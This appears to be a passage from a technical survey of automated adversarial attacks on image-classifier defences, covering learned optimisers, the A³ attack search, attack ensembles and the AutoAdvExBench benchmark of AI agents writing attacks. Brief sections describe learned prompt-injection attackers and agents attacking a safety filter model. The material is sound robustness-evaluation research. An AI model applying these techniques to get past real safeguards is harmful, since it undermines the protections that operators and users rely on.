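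A new kind of defence can change what the attacker has to do before optimisation begins, such as replacing a filter on the backward pass or correcting an inconsistent loss. MAMA does not learn how to choose a loss or repair a gradient.

In Xiong and Hsieh's equations, the state starts at zero and there are no constant terms, which networks of this kind usually have. In the extreme case where the gradient is also zero, as it can be on a very confident model, $h_1 = \tanh(0) = 0$ and $\delta_1 = \tanh(0) = 0$. The same happens at every later step, so the image never changes. PGD also stops when the gradient is zero, which is why Croce and Hein designed the DLR loss.

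Yang and colleagues can reply that adversarial training is the most durable defence, so an attack that works well on it covers the cases where an accurate figure matters most. Their optimiser, trained on CIFAR-10, also worked without retraining on models for CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and ImageNet, which has much larger images. That is good evidence that it had learned something general about increasing the loss of a robust network, though these models were also adversarially trained. An attack that was as accurate but needed less computation would be useful for a leaderboard such as RobustBench, which excludes most other kinds of defence.

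Training on a wider range of defences might extend the method. A recurrent network trained on randomised defences could learn to accumulate gradients over many steps, which would partly replace EOT. Finding a new loss or a substitute for a filter would be harder, because the network outputs only a direction for the next step, and the program would need to make other kinds of choice as well.

### Learning without gradients at test time

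Square Attack doesn't use the defence's gradients, so it should be less vulnerable to gradient masking. *Meta-Learning the Search Distribution of Black-Box Random Search Based Adversarial Attacks* (Yatsura, Metzen and Hein, 2021) applied the idea of learning to this attack. Its success depends on how quickly its random squares shrink, and people had set that schedule by hand. The original version halves the area of each square after 0.1%, 0.5%, 2%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the allowed queries. AutoAttack's version starts with larger squares and shrinks them as if it had 10,000 queries, although it stops at 5,000.

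Yatsura and colleagues replaced the schedule with a small network, and used another to choose the colours. Both use the number of queries so far and a running measure of recent success, which for the square size is

$$R^t = \gamma R^{t-1} + (1-\gamma)\,\frac{r^t}{0.25},$$

where $r^t$ is 1 if the last square raised the loss and 0 if it didn't, and $\gamma$ controls how quickly old results lose their influence. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a current value of 1, a success raises the measure to 1.3 and a failure lowers it to 0.9. The trained network shrinks the squares more slowly when many of them succeed, so the attack adjusts to each image and model even though nobody retrains it.

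Yatsura and colleagues trained the attack using the gradients of a single adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model. They then ran it on 16 robust models from RobustBench, using only the models' scores. The table shows how much lower the measured accuracy was with this attack than with the better of the two handwritten schedules.

| Queries allowed | Mean gain (percentage points) | Smallest gain | Largest gain |
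|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4.29 | 3.1 | 5.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.87 | 2.7 | 5.4 |
| 2,500 | 1.63 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| 5,000 | 0.38 | −0.1 | 1.0 |

Learning helped most when queries were limited, a constraint that matters more to a real attacker than to someone measuring robustness. With 5,000 queries, the number AutoAttack usually allows, the advantage almost disappeared. On 1,000 test images, the learned attack reduced the TRADES model's robust accuracy to 58.7%, compared with 59.0% for the best handwritten schedule. RobustBench lists 53.08% for the complete AutoAttack.

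The attack also carried over to other data. On an adversarially trained ImageNet model, it cut the measured accuracy after 5,000 queries from 48.1% to 45.8%. Yatsura and colleagues also used it to try to make undefended ImageNet models produce one particular wrong label. On one of these models, 12.1% of the images resisted the attack, compared with 34.4% for the original Square Attack.

The learned attack carried over less well to a different threat model. Yatsura and colleagues took the network that had learned to set square sizes under an ℓ∞ budget, kept the colours random, and ran it under an ℓ2 budget on five models. With 1,000 queries or more, it did slightly worse than AutoAttack's handwritten schedule on all five. They had to train another network for ℓ2 to get a consistent improvement.

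Yatsura and colleagues found that a rule learned from just one adversarially trained model worked well enough on 16 others. These models therefore probably present an attacker with much the same problem, so MAMA's success on a further eight is weak evidence about other kinds of defence. Yatsura and colleagues' attack doesn't use gradients, which should help it against gradient masking, but the 16 models were all trained to be robust, so the experiment doesn't test this. The attack also needs informative scores, which some defences hide.

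Yatsura and colleagues trained on some CIFAR-10 test images but kept these separate from the 1,000 images they used for evaluation. Yang and colleagues also trained some of their optimisers on CIFAR-10 test images. Training a classifier on test images would be a serious error, but it matters less for an optimiser, which is a small rule that receives only gradients.

### Learned attacks since 2025

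Most recent learned attacks on language models train on the same defence they test. Nasr and colleagues' attack model sends prompts to the defended system, scores the replies and learns from the results. *PISmith* (2026) describes a similar method for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model processes, such as a web page. It trains a separate language model to write these instructions, using only the defended model's outputs.

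Training a new attacker for each defence avoids the problem of carrying an attack over from one defence to another, but the tester has to repeat the training each time. It also gives "unseen" a narrower meaning, since the attacker is tested on new examples but against the defence it trained on. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) trained a new attacker for each target, then had it write eight attacks for each of 108 examples it had not encountered.

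Two studies from 2026 come closer to MAMA's test. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* describes a learned starting point for altering images shown to commercial models that accept both images and text. After 200 rounds of further optimisation, the attack succeeded against GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on 87.0% of the images used in the optimisation and 59.7% of new ones. The paper reports that the attack also stayed effective when a defence processed the images first. Such processing is a different kind of defence from adversarial training, but the learned part of the attack is a change to the image, not a procedure for attacking each defence.

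In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents developed attack algorithms on the artificial task of making language models produce random sequences of tokens. *Claudini* reports that the algorithms also worked for prompt injection against an adversarially trained model. This is a harder test than moving an attack between twelve similar image classifiers, because both the goal and the defence were new. But adversarial training also leaves a language model's basic operation unchanged, so an algorithm that optimises a prompt against the model's outputs can run on it without modification. In the other *Claudini* experiment, the agents developed their algorithms directly on the target, a safeguard model that filters harmful requests.

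## Searching automatically for a tailored attack

Many of the changes that broke defences in the 2020 study, such as a larger step size or a different loss, were simple enough for a program to try. Such a program follows the same procedure for every defence but produces a different attack for each one, so it falls between AutoAttack and an attack designed by hand.

Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, built such a program, Adaptive AutoAttack (A³). They collected the techniques that recur in published adaptive attacks and turned them into parts that a search can combine. A³ needs the code that runs the defence, but not the training data or the training method. It runs a new search for each defence, whereas MAMA reuses what it learned from other defences.

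### The parts

The table lists what A³ can choose.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Change to the network | Remove a layer, or apply BPDA with one of three substitutes |
| Attack algorithm | FGSM, PGD, APGD, Carlini–Wagner, DeepFool, FAB, Square Attack, NES |
| Settings | Step size, number of steps, random starts, repeats, number of draws for EOT |
| Loss | Cross-entropy, margin loss, DLR, the true class's score alone, or distance from another image's scores |
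| Form of the loss | Towards one wrong class, away from the right class, or the difference between the two; computed from scores or from probabilities |

FGSM takes a single step in the direction of the gradient's sign. DeepFool treats the boundaries between classes as straight and looks for the shortest way across one. NES estimates the slope by comparing the model's outputs at many randomly altered copies of the image, so it needs no gradients. Yao and colleagues kept old, weak attacks such as FGSM in the list because a weak attack sometimes evades a detector that catches a strong one.

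The BPDA substitutes are the identity function, which returns its input unchanged, and two small networks that A³ trains to imitate the component. The best choice depends on the component. On thermometer encoding, a 50-step APGD attack reduced accuracy to 18.5% with the identity function and to 3.7% with the larger network. On a defence that compresses images as JPEGs, the identity function worked best.

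If $t$ is the change to the network and $s$ the attack, A³ computes

$$x' = s(x,\, t(f)),$$

and then checks whether $x'$ fools the complete defence $f$. An image that fools only the altered copy doesn't count, so A³ can try crude changes to the network without risking a false success.

### The search

A³ scores each candidate attack on a set of images $D$. In slightly simplified form, the score is

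$$\text{score}(a) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \big[\, c(x, x') + w\, \ell(x') \,\big],$$

where $c$ is 1 if the altered image $x'$ fools the defence and 0 otherwise, $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss, and $w$ is a small weight. The second term only breaks ties. If two attacks each fool 70 of 100 images, A³ prefers the one that raises the loss further. (The paper prints the term as $-\lambda\ell$, so $\lambda$ has to be negative for a higher loss to help an attack.)

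A³ first searches for useful changes to the network. Using APGD with the cross-entropy loss, it tries BPDA wherever applicable and then tries removing each layer whose input and output have the same size. It keeps the best version for the rest of the search. This order saves time, but A³ could discard a change that helps only with a different loss.

Next, A³ builds a sequence of three attacks. It searches for the best single attack, sets aside the images on which that attack succeeds, and repeats the search on the rest. In each round it tries 64 combinations of algorithm, settings and loss. A statistical method called a Tree of Parzen Estimators proposes combinations similar to those that have scored well so far. In a separate test with 100 trials, this method achieved scores averaging 1.3 points better than random choice.

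Running all 64 attacks on 10,000 test images would take far too long. A³ therefore uses successive halving, in which poor candidates drop out early and the survivors face more images:

| Stage | Attacks | Images per attack | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 100 | 6,400 |
| 2 | 16 | 200 | 3,200 |
| 3 | 4 | 400 | 1,600 |

Each stage keeps the best quarter of the attacks and doubles the number of images, so the number of runs halves each time. The whole round needs 11,200 runs instead of 640,000. A³ also limits how long an attack may run on each image, usually to between half a second and three seconds, and rejects any attack that exceeds the limit. With these settings, the search takes at most about a third longer than the maximum time the finished sequence could take on the full test set.

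### A search on one defence

One defence that Yao and colleagues tested adds two components to JEM, a classifier also trained as a generative model. The first compresses each image as a JPEG before classification, which blocks the gradient. The second, a layer called a reverse sigmoid, distorts the scores after classification so that their gradients mislead an attacker.

A³ first tries BPDA on the JPEG step. With the three substitutes, APGD leaves 84.0%, 84.9% and 86.2% accuracy, so none helps much while the reverse sigmoid is still in place. A³ then tries removing layers. Neither the JPEG step nor the reverse sigmoid changes the size of its input, so A³ can remove both and attack plain JEM.

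Now that it has useful gradients, the search first chooses APGD with the margin loss, then APGD with a targeted DLR loss on the images that survive. Its third choice, FGSM, is unlikely to fool any more images after two runs of APGD. Yao and colleagues explain that when no candidate fools any of the remaining images, the tie-breaker decides and the choice is more or less arbitrary.

Finally, A³ runs the sequence and checks the images on the defence with both components restored. Robust accuracy is 5.24%, compared with 5.16% for JEM alone, so the two components add almost no robustness. AutoAttack measured 15.27% on the same defence, even though Yao and colleagues had added BPDA to it. A reader of that figure would have concluded that the components tripled JEM's robustness.

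A³ removed the reverse sigmoid through trial and error, whereas a human expert would probably have removed it after reading the code and recognising what it did.

### The test on 24 defences

Yao and colleagues compared A³ with AutoAttack on 24 CIFAR-10 models. They used AutoAttack's version for randomised defences where appropriate and added BPDA where a component had no derivative, so A³'s advantage isn't due to a poorly configured AutoAttack. The table gives robust accuracy for the main cases at A³'s standard settings. For detectors, this is the share of accepted images that the model classifies correctly.

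| Kind of defence | Model | AutoAttack | A³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Five leading RobustBench models | 57.14% to 62.80% | Within 0.1 points |
| Detector | Rejects images when the classifier's confidence is low | 77.64% | 39.54% |
| Detector | Separate network trained to recognise adversarial examples | 6.17% | 3.04% |
| Detector | Turning a Weakness into a Strength | 6.25% | 3.07% |
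| Randomised | Input transformations | 22.30% | 12.14% |
| Randomised | Adversarially trained model with random rotation | 49.53% | 41.99% |
| Randomised | JEM with random rotation | 22.29% | 13.45% |
| Gradient masking | k-Winners-Take-All | 19.82% | 11.11% |
| Gradient masking | k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training, budget 4/255 | 64.91% | 63.56% |
| Gradient masking | k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training, budget 8/255 | 5.40% | 2.31% |
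| Gradient masking | JEM with JPEG compression and reverse sigmoid | 15.27% | 5.24% |

Tailoring the attack made no practical difference on the adversarially trained RobustBench models. A³ mostly selected variations of APGD, which AutoAttack already runs. This is further evidence that a fixed attack is adequate for evaluating these models.

Yao and colleagues report that A³ found 3.0 to 50.8 percentage points more adversarial examples on ten models. At the standard settings, nine of the ten showed gains of at least 3.0 points, the largest being 38.1. The tenth, the k-Winners-Take-All model at 4/255, required a much longer time limit. The gain of 50.8 points came from using eight attacks instead of three on the low-confidence detector.

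In three of the nine cases, AutoAttack had already brought accuracy below 7%, so the extra examples wouldn't change anyone's opinion of the defence. They matter most for the low-confidence detector. Its 77.64% accuracy under AutoAttack would have made it look stronger than any of the leading RobustBench models, and A³ halved that figure. None of the attacks in the search space is designed to account for detectors, but A³ counts an attack as successful only if the detector accepts the altered image, so the search favours attacks that happen to get past it.

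Some of the gains on randomised defences came from extra computation. A³ took 374 minutes to attack JEM with random rotation, while AutoAttack took 114, partly because the search had chosen slow settings. Its result of 13.45% is well above the 5.16% for JEM alone. Either rotation makes JEM somewhat more robust, or A³ still missed many adversarial examples.

Yao and colleagues also checked which parts of the search mattered, using the nine models they tested at 4/255. When the search could use only FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, tuning their settings lowered accuracy by an average of 5.5 points more than the best of the four did at default settings. The tuned attacks typically used steps of a tenth of the perturbation budget instead of a fortieth, and more than 60 steps instead of 40. The search thus found better PGD settings, as a NeurIPS reviewer of the 2020 study had suspected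 an automatic method should. Letting the search change the loss lowered accuracy by another three points on average.

The attacks that A³ finds usually run faster than AutoAttack, but finding them takes extra time. In published timings at the standard settings, AutoAttack needed about 109 hours for all 24 models on one consumer graphics card, and A³ needed about 256 hours including the search. A³ therefore took an average of under 11 hours of computation per defence, and nobody had to design the attack.

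### How much the time limit matters

For the k-Winners-Take-All model at 4/255, A³ normally allowed each attack one second per image. It found an attack that left 63.56% accuracy, close to AutoAttack's 64.91%. When Yao and colleagues raised the limit to 30 seconds, accuracy fell to 17.70%.

The successful attack was NES with a margin loss, which resembles the handcrafted attack on k-Winners-Take-All. NES had already been in the search space, but it was too slow for the one-second limit. Finding the attack took about 26 hours and running it took another 38, compared with less than three hours for AutoAttack.

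A developer who ran both programs at their standard settings would have seen results within 1.4 points of each other and might have taken the agreement as confirmation, although both were more than 45 points too high. Yao and colleagues list this as a limitation, because the search doesn't consider an attack's running time when choosing what to try. A tester has to decide in advance whether to allow slow attacks, even when a fast one would have been enough.

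Reducing the search budget weakened the attack only slightly on the other eight models of this group. When A³ started each search with 50 images instead of 100, which roughly halved the search time, average robust accuracy rose from 9.96% to 10.12%. Yao and colleagues left the k-Winners-Take-All model out of this experiment because its results varied too much between runs. A small budget therefore seems to be enough for many defences, but we can't tell from the results on those defences which one needs a budget thirty times as large.

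### Compared with attacks designed by hand

Three of the 24 defences allow a direct comparison with a handcrafted attack that was not in the search space.

| Defence | AutoAttack | A³ | Handcrafted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-confidence detector | 77.64% | 39.54% with three attacks, 26.87% with eight | 31.6% |
| k-Winners-Take-All, budget 8/255 | 5.40% | 2.31% | 0.16% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | 6.25% | 3.07% | 0% |

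The low-confidence detector's own developers designed the handcrafted attack on it. Their version of PGD tries to make the classifier confident in a wrong answer and undoes steps that don't help. It left 36.9% accuracy, or 31.6% when they combined it with black-box attacks. A³ chose a similar combination of Square Attack, which uses no gradients, and APGD with a margin loss on the probabilities, which also pushes the model towards confident errors. A³ did worse than the developers with three attacks but better with eight, even though it couldn't undo steps.

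This is the only one of the three comparisons that A³ won, and it was against attacks that developers ran on their own defence. Such attacks have often been weak, so the result is good evidence that A³ can improve on the tests in a typical defence paper. It is weaker evidence of how A³ would compare with an experienced outside attacker.

On the other two defences, A³ was compared with attacks by Tramèr and colleagues, which did better both times. For k-Winners-Take-All, Yao and colleagues removed NES from the search space, because including it would have shown only that A³ could select an attack already known to work. A³ instead selected Square Attack, run with three different losses, which left 2.31% robust accuracy.

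Against Turning a Weakness into a Strength, A³ could not search along a line between two images, as the handcrafted attack did. It instead found PGD with a simple loss that only lowers or raises one class's score. This attack was weak enough to avoid the overconfident predictions that the detector looks for. Tramèr and colleagues had left open whether matching the scores of an ordinary image would work here. A³'s search space included this method, but the search didn't select it. With only 64 trials per round, that is weak evidence that the method fails.

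The gaps of two or three points matter little, since a defence with 3% robust accuracy is effectively broken. However, these two defences are poor tests of whether a search can replace an expert, because AutoAttack had already reduced both to about 6% or less. A harder test would use defences that withstand AutoAttack but not an expert's attack, and only one of the three comparisons comes close to this.

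A³ also had some benefit of hindsight, because Yao and colleagues assembled its parts after studying how people had broken earlier defences, including those in the 2020 study. They tested only three of the thirteen defences in that study.

### Chains and ensembles built by a program

A slightly earlier program searched a narrower space. *Composite Adversarial Attacks* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) arranged existing attacks in a chain, so that each one starts from the image the previous one produced. An early attack can bring the image near the boundary between two classes, which gives the next attack a better starting point. After each attack, the program checks the total change from the original image and reduces it if it exceeds the budget.

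The program chooses from 32 operations, one of which does nothing, and sets the strength and number of steps for each. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of chains of operations, combines and mutates them, and favours those that succeed on more images in fewer steps. The program can't remove layers or substitute a component's gradient.

The chains lowered robust accuracy by 0.07 to 0.87 points more than AutoAttack did on seven CIFAR-10 models, most of them adversarially trained, and by about two points more on two ImageNet models with an ℓ∞ budget. Mao and colleagues also searched on one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model and reused the chain on the others. A new search for each CIFAR-10 model improved on this by only about 0.1 points on average, so tailoring the attack to each of these models helped little, as A³'s results later confirmed. Mao and colleagues caution that a chain may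 not carry over to other kinds of defence.

Chaining attacks made a much bigger difference when there was no limit on pixel changes. Two defences had nearly 100% accuracy against each available attack alone, including fog, blur and rotation, but chains of the same attacks cut their accuracy to around zero.

Later work has improved the search. *A Multi-objective Memetic Algorithm for Auto Adversarial Attack Optimization Design* (2022) reports reducing the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 model defended by regularisation to 1.88%, compared with 3.0% and 3.8% for two versions of the earlier chain search. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022) breaks known attacks into interchangeable components and recombines them into a very large number of attacks, most of them new.

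*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (Liu, Peng and Tang, 2022) presents another program, AutoAE, which automates the construction of an ensemble like AutoAttack. AutoAE starts with an empty list and repeatedly adds the attack that fools the most additional images per step of computation. An attack can only add images that the earlier ones missed, so its contribution shrinks as the list grows. The paper uses this property to prove that the ensemble fools at least a fraction $1 - 1/e$ (about 63%) of the number of images fooled by the best possible ensemble of the same attacks with the same number of steps.

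The guarantee holds only for the defence and images used to build the ensemble, and it does not cover attacks outside the pool. In practice, AutoAE still worked well on other defences. Liu and his co-authors built two ensembles on older adversarially trained models and ran them unchanged on 45 leading RobustBench defences, obtaining the lowest accuracy then known on 29 of them. The differences were tiny, with the ensemble beating AutoAttack by 0.01 to 0.09 points on the ten highest-ranked CIFAR-10 models with an ℓ∞ budget. Once built, such an ensemble is a generic attack, even though a program designed it.

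*Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) presents a different method that is also called A³. The attack records which random starting directions have led to adversarial examples on the current model, favours similar directions on later restarts, and abandons images that seem hard to attack. On nearly 50 models, it reached lower robust accuracy than existing methods with about a tenth of the iterations. It adapts to each model only in where it starts and how it divides its effort, and does not search over algorithms or losses.

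### Parts that are missing

Yao and colleagues say that their search space is incomplete and that experts will still have to design new kinds of attack. A³ can combine known parts in ways nobody has tried, but it can't create new parts.

Attacks from other studies show where this limit would apply. The attack on The Odds are Odd combined PGD, EOT and matching another image's scores. A³ has all three, so it could in principle have assembled that attack. The attack on Ensemble everything everywhere replaced CrossMax, the rule that combines the answers from several layers, with a simple average, and A³ has no such replacement. It couldn't remove CrossMax either, because it removes only layers whose input and output are the same size, and CrossMax turns several sets of scores into one.

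Once somebody has thought of a new part, it is easy to add to the search space, and a larger space need not slow the search much. When Yao and colleagues quadrupled the search space by adding useless attacks and losses, A³ did as well as before with 50% more trials. An expert who breaks one defence can therefore make the technique available for testing every later one.

Whether a search can invent something depends partly on how small its parts are. Xia, Li and Li (2021), in *Tightening the Approximation Error of Adversarial Risk with Auto Loss Function Search*, gave a program no finished losses at all. It built formulas from the model's scores, the true label, the numbers 0 and 1, and twelve operations such as addition, logarithm and maximum. The program began with 100 random formulas and tested each by running ten steps of PGD on 1,000 images. It then combined and mutated the best ones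 for 50 generations. One of the resulting losses, after simplification, is

$$\sum_i \exp\!\left(10\, \frac{p_i}{\max_j p_j}\right),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to class $i$. The most probable class always contributes the same amount, so the attack can raise the loss only by bringing other classes closer to it. The true label doesn't appear in the formula, which makes it unlike the usual handwritten losses.

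On ten adversarially trained models, the best formulas lowered measured accuracy by 0.2 to 1.6 points more than the best of three handwritten losses. Five simplified formulas also beat those losses by 0.8 to 2.4 points on seven models that the search hadn't used. A single 100-step PGD attack with a discovered loss came close to matching the full AutoAttack. The TRADES model's accuracy was 52.94% under this attack and 53.08% under AutoAttack, and an AWP model's was 56.32% and 56.17%, respectively.

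*MOS-Attack* (2025) addresses a related problem, finding losses that work well together. It optimises a set of altered images under several losses at once. With eight losses, it did better on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet than eight separate single-loss attacks.

Xia and colleagues showed that a program can find a useful loss that no person had proposed, but they tested it only on adversarially trained models, where a new loss could improve little on existing attacks. The losses were also short formulas that took seconds or minutes to test. A substitute for CrossMax, or a search along a line, would instead be a piece of code, and random mutations of code rarely produce anything that runs. *Claudini* avoids this problem by having a language model write the changes to the attack algorithm.

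## AI agents that write the attack

A search over fixed parts fails when breaking a defence requires a part that isn't on its list. An AI agent, which is a language model that can run programs and act on the results, is less restricted because it writes the attack as code. It can read a defence's paper and source code, work out why an ordinary attack would fail, write a replacement for the component responsible, then test and revise it. A³ had no substitute for CrossMax, the rule that hid the gradients in Ensemble everything everywhere. An agent could write one in a few lines if it recognised that CrossMax was the problem.

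Carlini and colleagues built the benchmark AutoAdvExBench to measure how often agents succeed at writing these attacks. They chose the task partly because researchers publish papers on this work, so an agent that did it well would be immediately useful. The task is also easy to mark, since a program can run the defence on the altered images and count the errors.

### From 612,495 papers to 51 defences

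The team started with almost every paper uploaded over ten years to arXiv, a large research archive, and narrowed the collection in stages.

| Stage | Papers left |
|---|---|
| Papers on all subjects | 612,495 |
| A simple statistical classifier picks out adversarial machine learning | Just over 10,000 |
| GPT-4o picks out possible defences | 1,652 |
| People select distinct defences with public code | 211 |
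| People get the code to run | 46 |

In the manual stage, the team kept only a few of the dozens of adversarial training variants. These differ in how developers train the model, but an attack that works on one will probably work on the others.

The last stage removed 165 of the 211 papers (78%), mostly because of missing instructions or outdated software, such as version 0.11 of the machine-learning library TensorFlow. Carlini and colleagues stress that removal doesn't mean a paper is wrong, because in many cases they couldn't assemble the right combination of software. But an outsider who wants to attack a published defence, by hand or automatically, will often have to repair or rebuild it first.

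The 46 papers correspond to 51 implementations because some papers propose several defences, and for some the team included both the developers' code and another group's version.

For comparison, the team added 24 defences from a self-study course that Carlini and Alexey Kurakin wrote at Google in 2020. These also come from the research literature, but the course presents each one in code that is as short and clear as possible. The paper likens them to capture-the-flag challenges, which are practice puzzles for security professionals.

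### What counts as a break

For each defence, the agent receives the source code, a working function that runs the defence, the perturbation budget and 1,000 images. It has to return altered versions of the images that stay within the budget, which is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and 0.3 for MNIST. There is no limit on computation or attempts. The agent can also receive the defence's paper, but in early experiments this didn't help and sometimes made the results worse. The agents usually got stuck before a description of the defence would have been useful.

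An attack succeeds if it reduces a defence's accuracy to less than half of what it is on unaltered images. For example, if a defence classifies 90% of unaltered images correctly, the agent has to reduce the defence's accuracy to below 45%.

Some defences may never fall below this threshold. The benchmark's TRADES model has 85.4% accuracy without an attack, so an agent would have to bring it below 42.7%. The strongest known attacks on the TRADES model in RobustBench leave about 53%. An agent as good as the best human attackers would therefore probably fail on TRADES and on other adversarially trained models in the collection, so a score of 100% may be impossible. Carlini and colleagues prefer to report the robust accuracy of every defence, which requires no threshold.

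### How the agent works

The team first gave three language models the code and paper for each defence and asked them to write an attack. None of the models broke any defence, even with eight attempts each. When the models could run their code and correct it up to 30 times, they broke three defences between them. Agents designed to fix software bugs did little better, even when the team presented the failed attack as the bug.

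Breaking a defence takes several difficult steps, and a mistake in any of them ruins the attack. The team therefore built an agent that completes four tasks in order:

1. Write a function that takes an image as an array of numbers and returns the defence's class probabilities.
2. Make the function differentiable, so that it has gradients to follow.
3. Run FGSM, the single-step attack, to check that the gradient leads towards errors.
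4. Extend this to an attack with many steps, such as PGD, and return the altered images.

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16, using a library that can't compute gradients. The agent first rewrites the rounding in a library that can, and checks that the outputs still match. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so the agent then applies BPDA, treating the rounding as the identity function on the backward pass. If one FGSM step makes the model less accurate, the agent moves on to PGD.

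The agent can read and write files, run any code, and use a tool that checks whether it has finished a task. But the researchers wrote the plan, and the plan's last two steps are standard attacks. The agent does most of the tailoring in the second step, where it has to decide how to get useful gradients from an unfamiliar defence.

### Results from 2025

The March 2025 version of the paper and the version published at the ICML conference that summer report different sets of agents.

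| Version | Attacker | Teaching versions broken | Real implementations broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| ICML 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| ICML 2025 | Best ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

The 13% success rate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is uncertain. The March text has six successes out of 51, which is just under 12%, but a caption has nine. Carlini and colleagues kept the 13% figure in the ICML version.

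As in AutoAttack, an ensemble helps because different attackers fail on different defences. In the March version, no single agent broke more than 11 of the real implementations, but together the agents broke 14. Models that reason at length before answering generally did worse than the others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also less successful when one of these models, o3-mini, advised it after every five actions.

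In March, the agents' language model cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, and working through all 75 defences took 24 to 56 hours on a machine with one graphics processor.

Experts had already attacked several of the same defences by hand. The table compares their results with the best result from any agent in the March version. The implementations and settings differ, so the comparison is only rough.

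| Defence | No attack | Best agent | Handcrafted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All | 85.0% | 2.0% | 0% to 0.16% |
| Test-time defence that makes altered copies of the image agree | 86.5% | 6.4% | 3.7% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | 49.1% | 36.4% | 0% |
| Test-time defence that removes noise with a generative model | 85.3% | 85.5% | 33.7% |
| Ensemble everything everywhere | 85.2% | 83.7% | 10.9% |

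Agents came close to the experts on the first two defences, which had been hard for fixed attacks, but achieved little or nothing on the last three. They also failed to lower the accuracy of the honeypot defence, which Carlini had broken on video.

Some of the agents' successes may not have needed a tailored attack, since Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that gradient-free attacks such as Square Attack can break many defences. They also warn that a success in the benchmark doesn't prove that the original defence is broken, because they simplified some defences or may have chosen poor settings for them.

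### Why real code was harder

The teaching versions contain the same kinds of weakness as the real implementations, but in research code the relevant lines may be among a thousand others. The March version reports the number of real implementations, out of 51, on which each agent completed each step.

| Step completed | GPT-4o | o1 | o3-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
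| Working function | 12 | 18 | 14 | 15 | 31 |
| Differentiable function | 9 | 14 | 12 | 12 | 22 |
| FGSM | 6 | 9 | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| PGD | 5 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 11 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed on 40 defences, and on half of these it never got the defence running in the required form. Many defences alter the image in ordinary Python code that is awkward to convert into array operations. For some randomised defences, the agent wrote a correct function but rejected it because the outputs weren't identical across runs.

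No agent broke any of the 16 defences written in version 1 of TensorFlow, an old release, because the agents kept calling functions that it doesn't have. Excluding those 16 defences raises Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate from 21% to 31% (11 out of 35). These failures reflect limited programming skill and are weak evidence about whether the agents could have designed an attack.

The later failures are more relevant to the dispute over tailoring. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to make nine working functions differentiable, almost always because a component had no obvious derivative. On nine other defences it produced a gradient that was useless for finding adversarial examples. In one case an agent had wrapped the whole defence in a block and written a gradient for it that returned the sum of the pixel values. PGD could run with this gradient, but it had nothing to do with how the defence classified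 images. When FGSM worked but PGD failed because of gradient masking, the agent never found the right fix.

The gap between the results on clean and real code reflects more than the messiness of the real code, because the two sets contain different mixtures of defences and some of the real ones may be impossible to push below the threshold. Testing on clean code alone would still have been misleading, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4 broke almost the same share of the clean teaching versions (75% and 79%), but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many of the real defences.

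### Whether the agents remembered published attacks

Other researchers had already published attacks on several of the benchmark's defences. A language model's training data might include those papers, or even the attack code. The model could then reproduce an old attack without working anything out, and would do worse on a defence that nobody had broken yet.

To check this, Carlini and colleagues gave the agents the published attack paper along with the defence. The success rate didn't improve significantly. If the agents couldn't use the paper when they had it, a vague memory of it probably didn't help much either.

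This is reasonable evidence for the models they tested, but it doesn't completely rule out that those models relied on memory, since a model could have learned working code that the paper doesn't contain. It also applies only to weak agents, because a stronger agent could make good use of an attack paper. A newer model's high score on the same 51 implementations would therefore be harder to interpret. The team suggests adding new defences to the benchmark as developers publish them. A defence published after a model's training ended would be a much cleaner test, and it is also the kind that testers most need to evaluate.

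### Agents since 2025

All of these figures come from models released in 2024 and 2025. The team's public collection of attack logs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, includes no model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and no AutoAdvExBench results for 2026 models appear to be available, so how well current models perform is unknown. Treating 37% as a ceiling would be a mistake, because the best single agent's score on real code rose from 21% to 30% between two versions of the same paper.

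*Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (Eniolade, 2026) tested an easier skill with a newer model. The agents had 40 turns to run a security test on small models that predict medical outcomes. They received written instructions with pseudocode for each attack, but no working code. Claude Sonnet 4.6, released in 2026, and the older GPT-4.1 each completed all 18 runs correctly, while GPT-4o completed 11.

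Two of the models could therefore turn a written description of an attack into working code very reliably, at least on small, tidy problems. The study is a single-author preprint, and its scoring system comes from another preprint by the same author. The agents also didn't have to choose the attack, so the study doesn't show whether newer models can diagnose an unfamiliar defence.

Work on language models gives more direct evidence that agents can design attacks. In *Claudini*, agents given more than 30 published attack methods produced attack algorithms that outperformed them. *Claudini* argues that this kind of automated research should be the minimum standard for testing a defence.

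### What remains of "cannot be automated"

The 2020 statement that adaptive attacks cannot be automated is too strong as a general rule. Agents from 2025 broke some real defences without an expert designing each attack. No single strategy works on every defence, but an agent can write different code for each one. Carlini and Tramèr, who both signed the statement, also helped create AutoAdvExBench, which would have no purpose if the statement were strictly true.

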